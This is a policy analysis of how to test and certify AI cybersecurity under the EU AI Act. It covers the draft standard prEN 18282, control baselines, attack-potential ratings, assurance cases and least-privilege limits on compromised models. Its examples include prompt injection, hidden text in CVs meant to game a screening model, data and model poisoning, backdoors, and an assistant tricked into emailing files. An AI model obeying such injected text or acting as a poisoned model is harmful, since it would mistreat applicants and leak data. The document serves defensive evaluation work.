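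Prompt injection may be especially hard to repair. Attackers once exploited a similar weakness in databases by hiding commands in ordinary form entries. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens. In June 2026, OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of generative AI's architecture (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already admitted that the problem may never be fully solved.

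A laboratory that checks a repair therefore needs attacks that the developer didn't use in training, including some of a different kind from those used. It must keep these attacks secret and replace them if they leak, because a developer who knows them can train the model to resist only those attacks. This makes the check less repeatable than a known-answer test for AES, which anyone can run using published answers.

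Some weaknesses of AI systems are in the ordinary software around the model, and engineers can fix them as they would in any other software. If an attacker can trick the recruiter's assistant into emailing files to outsiders, the company can block email to outside addresses. An engineer can then check the block without knowing how an attacker might word the instruction. But the assistant might still write a misleading summary of a reference, because no such block can distinguish it from an honest one.

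## How the draft European standard turns the law into tests

A provider needs tests for Article 15(5) that it can run before a sale, even though attackers adapt and test results go out of date. A working group of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, was assigned to write them. In May 2026 the group's draft, prEN 18282, entered public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments and vote.

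The drafters promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". For the application sorter, one goal might be to stop hidden text from getting unsuitable candidates onto the shortlist. The company's solution might be a filter that removes any text a recruiter can't see. The criteria would have to show whether the filter works well enough.

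DIN sells the complete draft in Germany from €149.80. The free preview ends in the definitions, before the clauses on measures and testing, but the introduction and contents list show how the standard works and how much space each subject gets.

### From circumstances to documentation

Clause 5 covers the provider's overall cybersecurity framework. Clauses 6 to 12 set out seven steps for the provider. The examples in the table are invented.

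| Clause | Step | Example for the application sorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Determine the relevant circumstances | Strangers can upload CVs; the assets include past applications and the model file |
| 7 | Identify AI-specific vulnerabilities | The software reads text that recruiters can't see |
| 8 | Identify threats | Candidates may add hidden text |
| 9 | Determine which risks are relevant and which to accept | Hidden text is common and puts honest candidates at a disadvantage |
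| 10 | Select and implement measures | Remove invisible text before scoring |
| 11 | Verify and test | Submit CVs with hidden text to the finished system |
| 12 | Document | Record the steps above and warn recruiters in the instructions for use |

Testing comes near the end, so it depends on the threats the provider identified earlier. A provider that never lists hidden text as a threat has no reason to choose or test a filter for it. Two laboratories could agree on every measurement and still reach different verdicts if one started from a longer list of threats.

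Some of the headings suggest that the standard protects against this. Clauses 7 and 8 each have a passage on the scope of AI-specific vulnerabilities or threats, and a binding annex covers AI-specific assets. If these work as minimum lists, a provider can't leave out a whole kind of attack by oversight.

### Five kinds of attack and five kinds of measure

Clause 10 follows Article 15(5) closely. For each of the Act's five categories, it has separate passages on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. By "control" the drafters mean limiting or containing the consequences over time. The result is a grid of 25 combinations, shown here with invented measures for the application sorter:

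| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Vet the people who label applications | Have a second person relabel a sample | Stop training on the suspect records | Retrain without them | Let separately trained models vote |
| Model poisoning | Check suppliers of components | Scan components for backdoors | Take the component out of use | Retrain from a clean one | Have recruiters review a sample of rejections |
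| Adversarial examples or evasion | Train on manipulated CVs | Compare visible text with extracted text | Send the CV to a recruiter | Correct the extraction software | Leave the final decision to a recruiter |
| Confidentiality attacks | Train with differential privacy | Look for unusual numbers of queries | Suspend the account | Make the scores less precise | Limit queries per account |
| Model flaws | Review the design | Search for known weaknesses | Switch off the affected function | Change the design and retrain | Restrict what the system may do |

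This is a sensible way to organise the measures because no known defence prevents every attack, and a standard that asked only for prevention would reward overconfidence. A company can also test some of the later measures without predicting the attacker's method. For example, it can simulate a breach and time how long its staff take to suspend the system.

Each column needs its own measurement. Testers can measure prevention by the attack success rate, but detection needs both the share of attacks caught and the share of false alarms. They can measure response in hours, and repair by the success rate of the same attack afterwards. For control, they could measure the damage from a successful attack, such as how many records an intruder obtains before a limit takes effect. A provider could fill all 25 cells with weak measures, so the grid is useful only if tests show how well each measure works.

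Clause 10 ends with a separate passage on generative AI, which is not divided into five kinds of measure. The passage starts on the same page as three passages on model flaws, and the testing clause starts on the next page. That leaves about a page at most, which is very little space to cover prompt injection and jailbreaks.

### Four pages on testing

Clause 11 covers five types of test:

- poisoning resistance testing
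- adversarial testing
- confidentiality testing
- testing for exploitation of the model or algorithm
- composite and red-team testing, in which people attack the system with its owner's permission

Two other headings address problems that can make a test result misleading. One concerns "life cycle triggers", presumably the events after which a provider has to test again, such as an update to the model. The other, "Attacker knowledge assumptions", covers part of a threat model. It appears only under adversarial testing, although what an attacker knows matters just as much for poisoning and leaks. No heading mentions the attacker's budget or number of attempts, but the text on test design may cover them.

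The last part of clause 11 is titled "Acceptance criteria". To turn the draft into a measurable requirement, this part would have to state what result counts as a pass, or explain how to choose it. The free preview doesn't include the text of any testing clause, so it doesn't show whether the standard sets passing values or, if not, who does.

Clause 11 takes up at most four pages, and the acceptance criteria share one page with parts of three other passages. That leaves no room for separate passing values for exam-marking software, medical devices and CV sorters, each against several kinds of attack. There might be room for a general rule for choosing such values, or for a few values that apply to everyone.

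The draft also has no normative references, which are other documents that a user of a standard must follow. Many standards use them to bring in a test method from elsewhere. Without them, the draft can't make RobustBench's procedure, or any other published test, compulsory just by referring to it. The draft has to spell out any compulsory method itself, in those four pages or elsewhere. RobustBench's rules are quite detailed even though they cover only image classifiers, so the draft probably contains rules for designing tests instead of a fixed test for each attack.

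### Objective criteria and justified exceptions

The introduction sets out four principles for interpreting the standard. The first two concern its scope. It is for high-risk systems, but others can use it, and it complements conventional security instead of replacing it. The other two limit what its "objective criteria" can achieve.

Under Principle 4, it is "not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks", and the standard provides no guarantee against every attack. The promised criteria can still be objective, because a laboratory can measure whether fewer than 5% of manipulated CVs succeed. Some may still succeed against a system that passes, so a pass does not prove that nobody can breach it.

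Principle 3 is harder to reconcile with that promise. The drafters accept that AI security techniques are more mature for some types of system than for others. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider can use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. For example, a small company might build its CV sorter on a language model that it can only query. It couldn't use Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which needs the model's files, but it could have recruiters review a random sample of rejections and explain the substitution in its documentation.

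That exception seems fair, but two companies could disagree about what is reasonably attainable, and under internal control each would judge its own case. An auditor can easily check that the documentation contains a justification, but has to use judgment to decide whether the justification is adequate.

How much this weakens the standard depends on whether the alternative has to pass the same test. If the company must show that recruiters catch, for example, nine in ten planted backdoors within a month, it has only changed how it meets the requirement. If it can also replace the test or lower the passing value, the criteria may no longer be common to all providers. The principle mentions alternative measures but not alternative results, which favours the stricter reading. But clause 9 also lets the provider decide on "risk acceptance", and accepting a high level of risk could have much the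 same effect as lowering the passing value.

### Fixed goals and flexible means

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, recommended a similar division between means and ends in 2024. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* accepts that concrete security measures "cannot be mandated in advance for every AI system". Standards can nevertheless define security objectives and say how to verify them through testing. (The brief gives its authors' views, which are not necessarily the Commission's official position.)

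The reasoning is that new threats and countermeasures keep appearing. If a standard had required one of the image defences that researchers broke within months, providers would have had to keep using it. An objective such as "no candidate can obtain another candidate's file" stays valid however attacks change.

According to the JRC paper, most objectives will probably apply to the whole system, especially where protections for a model or data set can't be perfectly effective. This suits protections outside the model, such as blocking the recruiter's AI assistant from emailing external addresses.

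An objective still needs a passing value. "Hidden text should not help candidates" could mean that it never helps or that it helps at most one candidate in twenty. The brief says standards should help providers choose metrics and thresholds for accuracy, and metrics for robustness. Its passage on cybersecurity mentions objectives and testing but neither metrics nor thresholds. But elsewhere the brief says providers should show that their risk measures work by testing them with suitable metrics and thresholds. Those risk measures presumably include security measures.

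The brief also warns that international standards tend to protect the organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. prEN 18282 does not entirely avoid this problem. Its introduction mentions fundamental rights, but a note to its definition of cybersecurity risk refers to harm "to an organization". A provider that followed the note literally could rate a leak of past applicants' names as negligible, and might then accept the risk without testing.

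### What the legal critics asked for

In February 2024, shortly before the AI Act became law, *The risk of unreliable standards* (Casarosa, 2024) called the Act's cybersecurity requirements too vague to support trustworthy certification. That criticism still holds for Article 15(5), which sets no thresholds for passing. Casarosa seems mistaken, however, in arguing that Article 15 deals only with the training of models and overlooks attacks on systems in use, such as model extraction. The article's list of attacks includes adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, both of which usually happen in use.

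In 2025, Nolte and colleagues made more specific requests. The draft now has a passage on most of them:

| Problem | Where the draft deals with it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without defining it | Risk acceptance in clause 9, acceptance criteria in clause 11 | Whether either contains a value |
| The Act doesn't define AI-specific vulnerabilities or say how to find them | Clause 7 | How complete the provider's search must be |
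| Article 15(5) mentions technical solutions but not organisational ones | The scope covers both; Annex B recommends organisational controls | Which organisational measures are binding, since Annex B is not |
| Performance must be "consistent" throughout the life cycle, with no measure of consistency | Life cycle triggers in clause 11 | How far results may vary between tests |
| "Model flaws" has no established meaning | A definition in clause 3 | When a weakness becomes a flaw, because the definition contradicts its own note |

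Nolte and colleagues also point out that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. They recommend research into "robustness hacking", which means choosing whichever metric gives the best result. If clause 11 lets providers choose the metric, the standard will need a rule against robustness hacking, such as requiring providers to commit to a metric before they see any results.

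Another disagreement is over what to test. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(5) as requiring a separate assessment of each component, from the training data to the model, followed by a combined assessment of the whole system. The JRC researchers prefer to set most objectives for the whole system. Separate tests help locate a weakness, but they don't show how well the components work together. Suppose a text filter misses 10% of hidden-text attacks and the model behind it, tested alone, fails on 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks succeed, but if the same attacks defeat both, 10% do. Only a test of the whole system can distinguish these cases, so the draft's "composite" testing matters more than its place near the end of the clause suggests.

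### Compliance questions for a recruitment tool

Until the standard is finished, providers have to work out for themselves what evidence Article 15 requires. Punzi and colleagues, some of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, have turned Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its annex on technical documentation into a toolkit for recruitment software, with 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The toolkit is their interpretation of the law, and they have not yet evaluated it empirically.

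Twenty-one of the questions concern Article 15(5). Several ask whether something exists, such as access controls or monitoring for tampering. Others ask the provider to describe and defend a choice. For example:

- Which people inside or outside the company might attack the system, and by what routes?
- How does the provider check the integrity of components from other companies?
- Does it have protocols against adversarial examples and "white-fonting", the use of white text that only software reads?
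- How often does it run automated penetration tests for AI-specific vulnerabilities, and why that often?
- Which measures does it have to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks?

Thorough answers would show an auditor a lot about how seriously the provider takes security. But none of the 21 questions is directly about what share of attacks succeeded, so a provider could answer all of them in detail without reporting any measurement of how well its system resists attacks.

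The numbers come in under Article 15(1), on the general duty to be secure. There the toolkit asks which quantitative indicators the provider used to assess its level of cybersecurity, which thresholds count as appropriate, and why. The provider thus chooses the quantity, the method and the passing value. Consider two possible answers for the application sorter:

| | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
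| First answer | Penetration tests per year | At least two |
| Second answer | Share of 100 unsuitable candidates who reach the shortlist within 50 attempts at adding hidden text | At most 5% |

Both answers give a number and a threshold that an auditor could check objectively. The first measures only how often the company looks for weaknesses, while the second measures how well the sorter resists one kind of attack. An auditor could use the required justification to reject the first answer, but a standard could rule it out more reliably by stating which kinds of indicator count.

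The toolkit also exposes a gap in clause 10. A company that builds its sorter on another company's general-purpose model is responsible for poisoning of that model. But the Act only requires the model's developer to give the company high-level information about the model, its development and the sources of its data. The more detailed documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Act also calls for written agreements to close such gaps, but a small recruitment company has little bargaining power against a large AI developer. Companies could therefore come to rely routinely on the exception for techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" when they address data and model poisoning.

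### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

Some providers may be able to show compliance without prEN 18282, because their systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, which Punzi and colleagues reproduce in the toolkit, they may do so by fulfilling that law's essential cybersecurity requirements. (This is a separate route from certification under the older Cybersecurity Act.)

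Under the same recital, a provider taking this route should still consider attempts by outsiders to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks, in its risk assessment for the Cyber Resilience Act. The assessment should also cover risks to fundamental rights where relevant. The provider of the application sorter would therefore still need to consider the dishonest contractor and the doctored CVs. The recital doesn't set a passing value either, so the problem of measurement remains.

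prEN 18282 could still be useful to such a provider as a guide. Its drafters adapted their definition of cybersecurity risk from the Cyber Resilience Act, and its measures concern the same attacks. But its catalogue entry links it only to the AI Act. Following it would not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act, and a provider would also have to protect the ordinary servers and software that the draft leaves to other standards.

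### From enquiry to publication

The enquiry started on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the draft's catalogue entry. It closed in Germany on 15 July. As of June, the catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date.

That date depends partly on emergency measures from October 2025. According to CEN and CENELEC (2025), their technical boards agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed AI drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A standard normally goes to a Formal Vote after the enquiry, but the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reports that the boards now allow a standard to skip this vote and be published directly if the enquiry vote is positive.

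Skipping the second vote saves time but makes mistakes harder to correct. CEN and CENELEC say that comments from a successful enquiry will go into the next version of a standard, which JTC 21 will start work on immediately after publication. Even if a national body correctly objected in July 2026 that the acceptance criteria are too vague, the first edition could therefore appear unchanged. An early second edition would, however, help with attacks that emerge in the meantime. Casarosa had complained that the Act sets no timetable for revising the specifications that the Commission may write if standards are missing. JTC 21 promises to start a revision but gives no deadline for finishing it.

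If the standard is published in January 2027 as forecast, the Commission will have to review it and providers will have to prepare in less than eleven months, before the high-risk rules apply to recruitment software on 2 December 2027. A company that has to retrain its model or renegotiate a supplier contract could easily need most of that time.

### Who sees the committee at work

Whoever sets any passing values in the standard will have to judge how much harm is tolerable, so it matters who does this. Casarosa noted that CEN and CENELEC receive the Commission's standardisation requests and also belong to the forum that advises the Commission on them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a seat in the forum too, but the legislators dropped a European Parliament proposal to give it a more prominent role.

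Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process lacked transparency and that a few large companies dominated it. It wanted the European Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations. The Commission defended its supervision in its reply to the Ombudsman. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. The Commission will check each finished standard against the Act, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

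These safeguards are better at catching a standard that misreads the Act than one that sets a poor test. Only one of the seven observers comes from the European Commission's unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy policy, and the Commission describes that official as less actively involved. Commission staff had also told the campaigners that they did not directly receive the committee's agendas and minutes and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

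In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures, and made this request public two days later in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

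The finished standard should be easier for the public to access than the draft. Anjinho noted in April, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing approved harmonised standards. The Court has not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. People who apply for jobs through a CV sorter may therefore be able to look up what it had to achieve to pass, but not who argued for a stricter or more lenient test.

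## Other ways to make AI security assessable

Inspectors license airlines and restaurants largely by checking how these businesses work. The sceptic's fourth premise is instead that a conformity test must give a fixed, repeatable verdict across many systems, which in practice means one pass mark for everybody. Security specialists have developed at least four alternatives to this. They can require good practice, rate the effort an attack takes, demand a structured argument about each system, or limit what a system can do once an attacker controls its model.

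Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations*, explain why the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement is hard to meet. Providers have to cope with diverse and complex technologies, assess risks specific to AI, and develop systems that are secure by design. The diversity of technologies is the biggest problem for a universal pass mark, because a figure that suits a CV sorter may be useless for a surgical robot. Hamon and colleagues also found no established security practices tailored to AI, so a regulator who wanted to require good practice in 2024 would have had little to cite.

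### Requirements on practice

Standards bodies and authorities have since written such practices down. The most prominent list is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which has 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the list builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI first published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 72 "trackable principles". The European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

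A provider starts with an inventory of its models, data and software. It then analyses the threats, chooses controls, tests the system before release and keeps logs afterwards. An auditor can check much of this quickly:

| ETSI's requirement | What an auditor can check | What the auditor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Publish cryptographic hashes of shared model components (short codes that change if the file changes) | Whether the file matches its hash | Whether the file had a backdoor before anyone hashed it |
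| Document where public training data came from | Whether the records exist | Whether somebody poisoned a source |
| Control access through interfaces, for example by limiting the rate of queries | Whether the limit works | How many queries a good copy takes |
| Test every system before release as part of a security assessment | Whether a test report exists | How many successful attacks are too many |

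The standard comes closest to requiring resistance in its provision that developers shall design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it doesn't specify which attacks or what share of them may succeed. Testing is compulsory, but ETSI only recommends using independent testers and testing again after a major update. Companies that operate AI systems may also consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls. Two companies could therefore follow the standard equally well and have very different levels of security.

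The cybersecurity guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, is not binding but gives more technical detail. Its tables pair typical vulnerabilities with controls. One example is a system that records attendance at work by recognising employees. An attacker could wear a T-shirt with a pattern that makes the system mistake one person for another, and the guide suggests techniques for spotting suspicious classifications.

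The guide also shows that some of this work can be done cheaply. In another example, a small company that sells software for deciding on public aid uses an ordinary office program to record which employees can access which data, models and tools. Several employees have more than one role, so the company needs this record before it can restrict anyone's access.

AESIA tells providers to document the "parameters used to measure cybersecurity", but the items it lists (a security plan, the assets and people involved, and the vulnerabilities with their controls) are not quantities. Elsewhere it asks for performance indicators with clear thresholds, including robustness metrics, but leaves the values to the provider.

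Lists of controls can also retain defences that no longer work. AESIA recommends defensive distillation against attacks that alter inputs. This technique trains a model on another model's probabilities to make it less sensitive to small changes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2016 that attackers could steer such models to a chosen wrong answer as easily as they could steer undefended ones. A company could implement and document the technique and gain almost no protection. AESIA warns that its catalogue is incomplete and refers readers to sources that are updated more often, but this helps more with adding new attacks than with removing old defences.

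Even a list that includes tests may only check that they took place. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into verification activities and separates controls on an organisation's processes from tests of a system's behaviour. The only activity it lists for robustness to attacks is red teaming, which it classes as a test. But the assessor examines whether adversarial testing "is conducted", so a system that failed every red-teaming exercise could still pass this check.

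These requirements are better at exposing bad providers than at identifying good ones. A company that can't say who labelled its training data probably can't rule out poisoning by a contractor, but a company with perfect records may still have missed the poisoning.

### Rating the attacker's effort

Makers of smartcards and other security products have long faced a similar problem, because no chip resists every possible attack. Many of them use the Common Criteria, an international framework under which laboratories evaluate the security of products. According to a guide from IPA, Japan's IT promotion agency, evaluators first search for possible vulnerabilities and then run penetration tests to check whether the product has them. They also rate the effort each attack would take, known in the framework as its attack potential.

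The general rules are in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Evaluators give points for five factors, which Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, lists as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. The window of opportunity is the access to the product that an attacker needs. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, give the range of points for four of the factors:

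| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (less than a week) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (difficult access) |

The points add up to a total that falls into one of five categories: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High. An attack that a layman can work out in a few days from public information, with unlimited access, gets 1 point plus any for equipment. An attack at the top of all four ranges gets 48 points plus any for equipment.

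A certificate then states which attackers the product resists. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that also certifies IT products, gives the example of AVA_VAN.2, an assessment level that assures resistance to attackers with Basic potential. The product can still pass if the evaluators find a weakness that takes Enhanced-Basic potential to exploit, but they have to report it. Specifying the attackers' potential is much more informative than referring to "unauthorised third parties", as Article 15(5) does, and a buyer who expects stronger attackers can ask for a higher level.

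The rating also puts very different attacks on one scale. Evaluators could rate both bribing a contractor and adding hidden text to a CV by the effort involved, without deciding how many queries equal one corrupted record. The scale measures only effort, though, so a leak of one file and a leak of every file get the same rating if they are equally hard to cause.

### Does attack potential transfer to AI?

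Nothing in the general method excludes AI, which could have its own version of the rating. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, from a European project on systems that keep software components strictly apart, describes the method as independent of any technology and explains that various fields have written their own versions. A European specification for testing biometric products, published in May 2026, already covers both resistance to attack and products based on machine learning, according to iTeh Standards' *Information Technology Standards* (2026).

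A bigger difficulty is that one person can find an attack on an AI system and thousands can reuse it. Suppose a team of experts with inside knowledge spends five months looking for a sentence that, hidden in any CV, gets the candidate onto the application sorter's shortlist. Then they post it online. The smartcard version of the rating gives separate points for finding an attack (identification) and carrying it out again (exploitation). With GlobalPlatform's figures, and leaving out access and equipment, the rating would look like this:

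| Factor | Finding the sentence | Reusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 6 | 3 |
| Expertise | 7 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 3 |

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* notes that an attack may be much easier to repeat once someone publishes a script. It still adds the points for the two phases because a complete attack needs both. Under that rule, the hidden sentence gets 25 points, although the attack is worth only 3 for every candidate after the first.

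Adding the phases makes sense if each new victim requires serious work. An attacker who has extracted the key from one smartcard may have to get hold of the next card and start cutting again. An attack on software spreads more easily, and GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". If finding an attack costs F and each use costs c, the average cost over N uses is

F/N + c

With F = €50,000 and c = €5, one use costs €50,005, but 10,000 uses cost €10 each. An AI version of the rating should therefore report the two phases separately and set a minimum for reuse. A provider could meet this minimum by detecting known attack texts, but evaluators would have to check that the texts don't work again after slight rewording.

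Attacks on AI systems also succeed only some of the time. Evaluators would have to agree on whether a prompt injection that works in 2% of attempts counts as an attack, and on how many attempts fit in the window of opportunity. Backdoors work in two stages, and GlobalPlatform notes that evaluations don't really consider attacks with several stages.

Two laboratories may also disagree about who counts as an expert. ENISA's smartcard guide addresses this by defining each factor and describing example attacks. AI evaluators would need similar definitions and examples, and would have to revise them often, because an automated attack program can let anyone who can run it carry out attacks that previously required an expert.

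A thorough evaluation is expensive for the maker of a CV sorter. The Common Criteria methodology alone is 471 pages long. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard, offers a cheaper option. It plans the evaluator's work in advance, so the company would know the cost beforehand, and it allows self-assessment at the basic level of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. But a two-week evaluation will usually miss an attack that takes two months to find, and a company that assesses itself has a reason to rate every attack as difficult.

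### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence for it. Engineers already write such cases for railways and nuclear plants, where nobody can test every possible accident. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes assurance cases as part of conformity assessment for AI.

For the application sorter, an assurance case about hidden text might look like this:

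| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 5 of 100 unsuitable candidates reach the shortlist within 50 attempts at adding hidden text |
| Argument | The software scores only text that recruiters can see, and it does so for every file format the company accepts |
| Evidence | A comparison of visible and extracted text for 10,000 CVs, and an attack exercise by outside testers |
| Residual risk | Visible sentences that manipulate the model |
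| Reasons to revise | A new model, a new file format or a successful attack |

An assessor can look for the weakest step in the case. If all 10,000 CVs were PDFs, the case has no evidence about Word files, however good the overall result. Bisconti and Galisai would also require providers to list the functions and interactions they have not tested, with a schedule for testing them. This list would be useful to an assessor, and few companies would provide it voluntarily.

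An assessor who approves a long argument one step at a time may easily overlook how the doubts add up. Suppose a claim depends on five steps and the assessor is 95% confident in each. Confidence that all five hold should then be about 77% if the steps are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they are not.

To make the evidence repeatable, Bisconti and Galisai redefine reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. A laboratory first fixes the software versions and the random numbers and measures a baseline. It then varies conditions such as the wording of prompts or the hardware, and reports how much the results change. Success rates of 4.1% and 4.6% from two laboratories could count as consistent, even if the model's individual answers differed every time. This method accounts for random variation, but not for an attacker who searches for a wording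 that works.

Bisconti and Galisai would leave thresholds to sector profiles. A general standard would define the tests, and a profile for each kind of use would set the results needed to pass. A hospital profile could require a diagnostic system to detect a minimum share of sick patients, while a rail profile could use the same family of tests with different limits. prEN 18282 would then not need a single threshold for both CV sorters and medical devices, but someone would have to write all the profiles, and the general standards are already late.

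When nobody knows the right threshold, one suggestion is to release the system in stages and monitor it for signs of trouble. This works reasonably well for accidents, which tend to show up in proportion to use, but an attacker can wait until the final stage, when there is more to gain.

The provider also has to revise the case whenever the model, the data or the operating conditions change significantly. ETSI (2026) has published TS 104 008, a specification for automated, continuous conformity assessment, because it considers audits at a single point in time no longer enough. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose automating the repairs as well. Their "Inspector" program would diagnose violations, and their "Mechanic" program would fix them and request a new inspection. They reject a single compliance score as the Inspector's output because it wouldn't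 show what the Mechanic needs to fix.

One of Marino and Lane's reasons is cost. They cite estimates that complying with the whole AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, or up to €400,000 for some types. Their paper is a research plan that sets design goals for the software and proposes a benchmark. An automated inspector could run the known attacks on the application sorter every night, which would be better than an annual audit, but people or other programs would still have to discover new attacks.

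Assurance cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved already assumed the plane was safe. The provider of a CV sorter would write its own assurance case under internal control, and might similarly assume that its system is secure.

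### Limits on a compromised model

None of these approaches makes the model itself much harder to fool. The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) therefore focuses on the rest of the system. It notes that the Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the complete system, and only indirectly to the model or any other component. The provider assesses the risks of the whole design and combines conventional security with controls specific to AI. A system with a vulnerable model can still comply if measures elsewhere reduce the risk enough.

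The recruiter's AI assistant reads references and can send email. Its developer could start by assuming that an attacker fully controls the model, and list what must not happen even then, such as an outsider receiving other candidates' files. The developer could then remove every permission the assistant doesn't need, which ETSI's baseline also requires, and put checks outside the model on the permissions that remain.

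A tester can then replace the model with a simple program that attempts every forbidden action. The program tries to open each candidate's file and email it to an outside address, and the system passes only if every attempt fails. No one has to invent a clever prompt, so two laboratories should get the same result. The test also covers undiscovered injection techniques, because the program acts as a model would under an attacker's complete control. The provable guarantees for small changes to images and for training data cover undiscovered attacks too, but this test depends on ordinary software that an engineer can inspect.

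The test misses any harmful action left off the list of forbidden actions, and permitted actions can also cause harm. If the assistant is allowed to write to candidates, a compromised model could put one candidate's salary in a message to another. The developer could prevent this by letting the assistant see only one candidate's file at a time, but the assistant would be less useful because it couldn't compare candidates.

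The approach works least well for the application sorter, because its scores are the harm. A compromised model needs no email access to reject every graduate of one college. The company could have recruiters review a random 10% of rejections. If the model wrongly rejected 30 graduates, the chance that recruiters would see at least one of them is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If the model targeted a single person, there would be only a 10% chance that the recruiter reviewed the rejection, and the recruiter would still have to notice that it was wrong. Reviewing every rejection would ensure that this one was checked, but it would also remove most of the reason to buy the software.

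The Joint Research Centre accepts that measures outside the model may not always be enough, and that compliance may be impossible for some high-risk systems based on emerging AI technologies. This conclusion follows from the Act. If nobody can limit the damage from a compromised model to an acceptable level, the Act doesn't oblige regulators to find a test that the system can pass.

### Choosing between the four

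The ratings below are judgements about how each approach would probably work for a provider like the maker of the application sorter.

| Approach | Repeatability | Cost to a small firm | Resistance to box-ticking | Coverage of new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements on practice | High, since auditors check records | Fairly low | Low | Poor until someone updates the list |
| Attacker effort | Medium, and better with shared example attacks | High, less with a fixed time | Fairly high, if outsiders carry out the attacks | Poor, because a published attack can overturn a rating |
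| Assurance cases | Low for the argument, higher for the measurements | Medium at first, then more with every revision | Depends on the assessor | Good only if the provider keeps revising |
| Limits on a compromised model | High | Low for removing a permission, high for human review | High | Good for forbidden actions, poor for harmful scores or advice |

The approaches work fairly well together. A small company could begin with ETSI's list and remove unnecessary permissions, which costs little, and spend most of its testing budget on the harm that remains. That harm would be misleading summaries for the recruiter's assistant and manipulated scores for the sorter. For the sorter, the company would need to measure how often attacks succeed or how much effort they take, and explain in an assurance case why the result is good enough.

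Conformity can rest on evidence that differs from system to system, so the sceptic's premise is too strong. But most of the alternatives still require someone to decide what counts as secure enough. Common Criteria evaluators work to a chosen level of attacker, sector profiles contain thresholds, and limits on what a compromised model can do start from a list of forbidden actions. Only requirements on practice can avoid this decision, and they provide the least evidence about whether an attack would succeed.

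The choice of assessor also matters. Under internal control, the maker of the sorter could rate its own attacks as difficult and find its own assurance case convincing, and an authority would need considerable expertise to prove it wrong. A claim that a system can't take a forbidden action is easier to dispute. If the company claims that its assistant can't email files to outsiders, the authority can rerun the test and see whether a file arrives.
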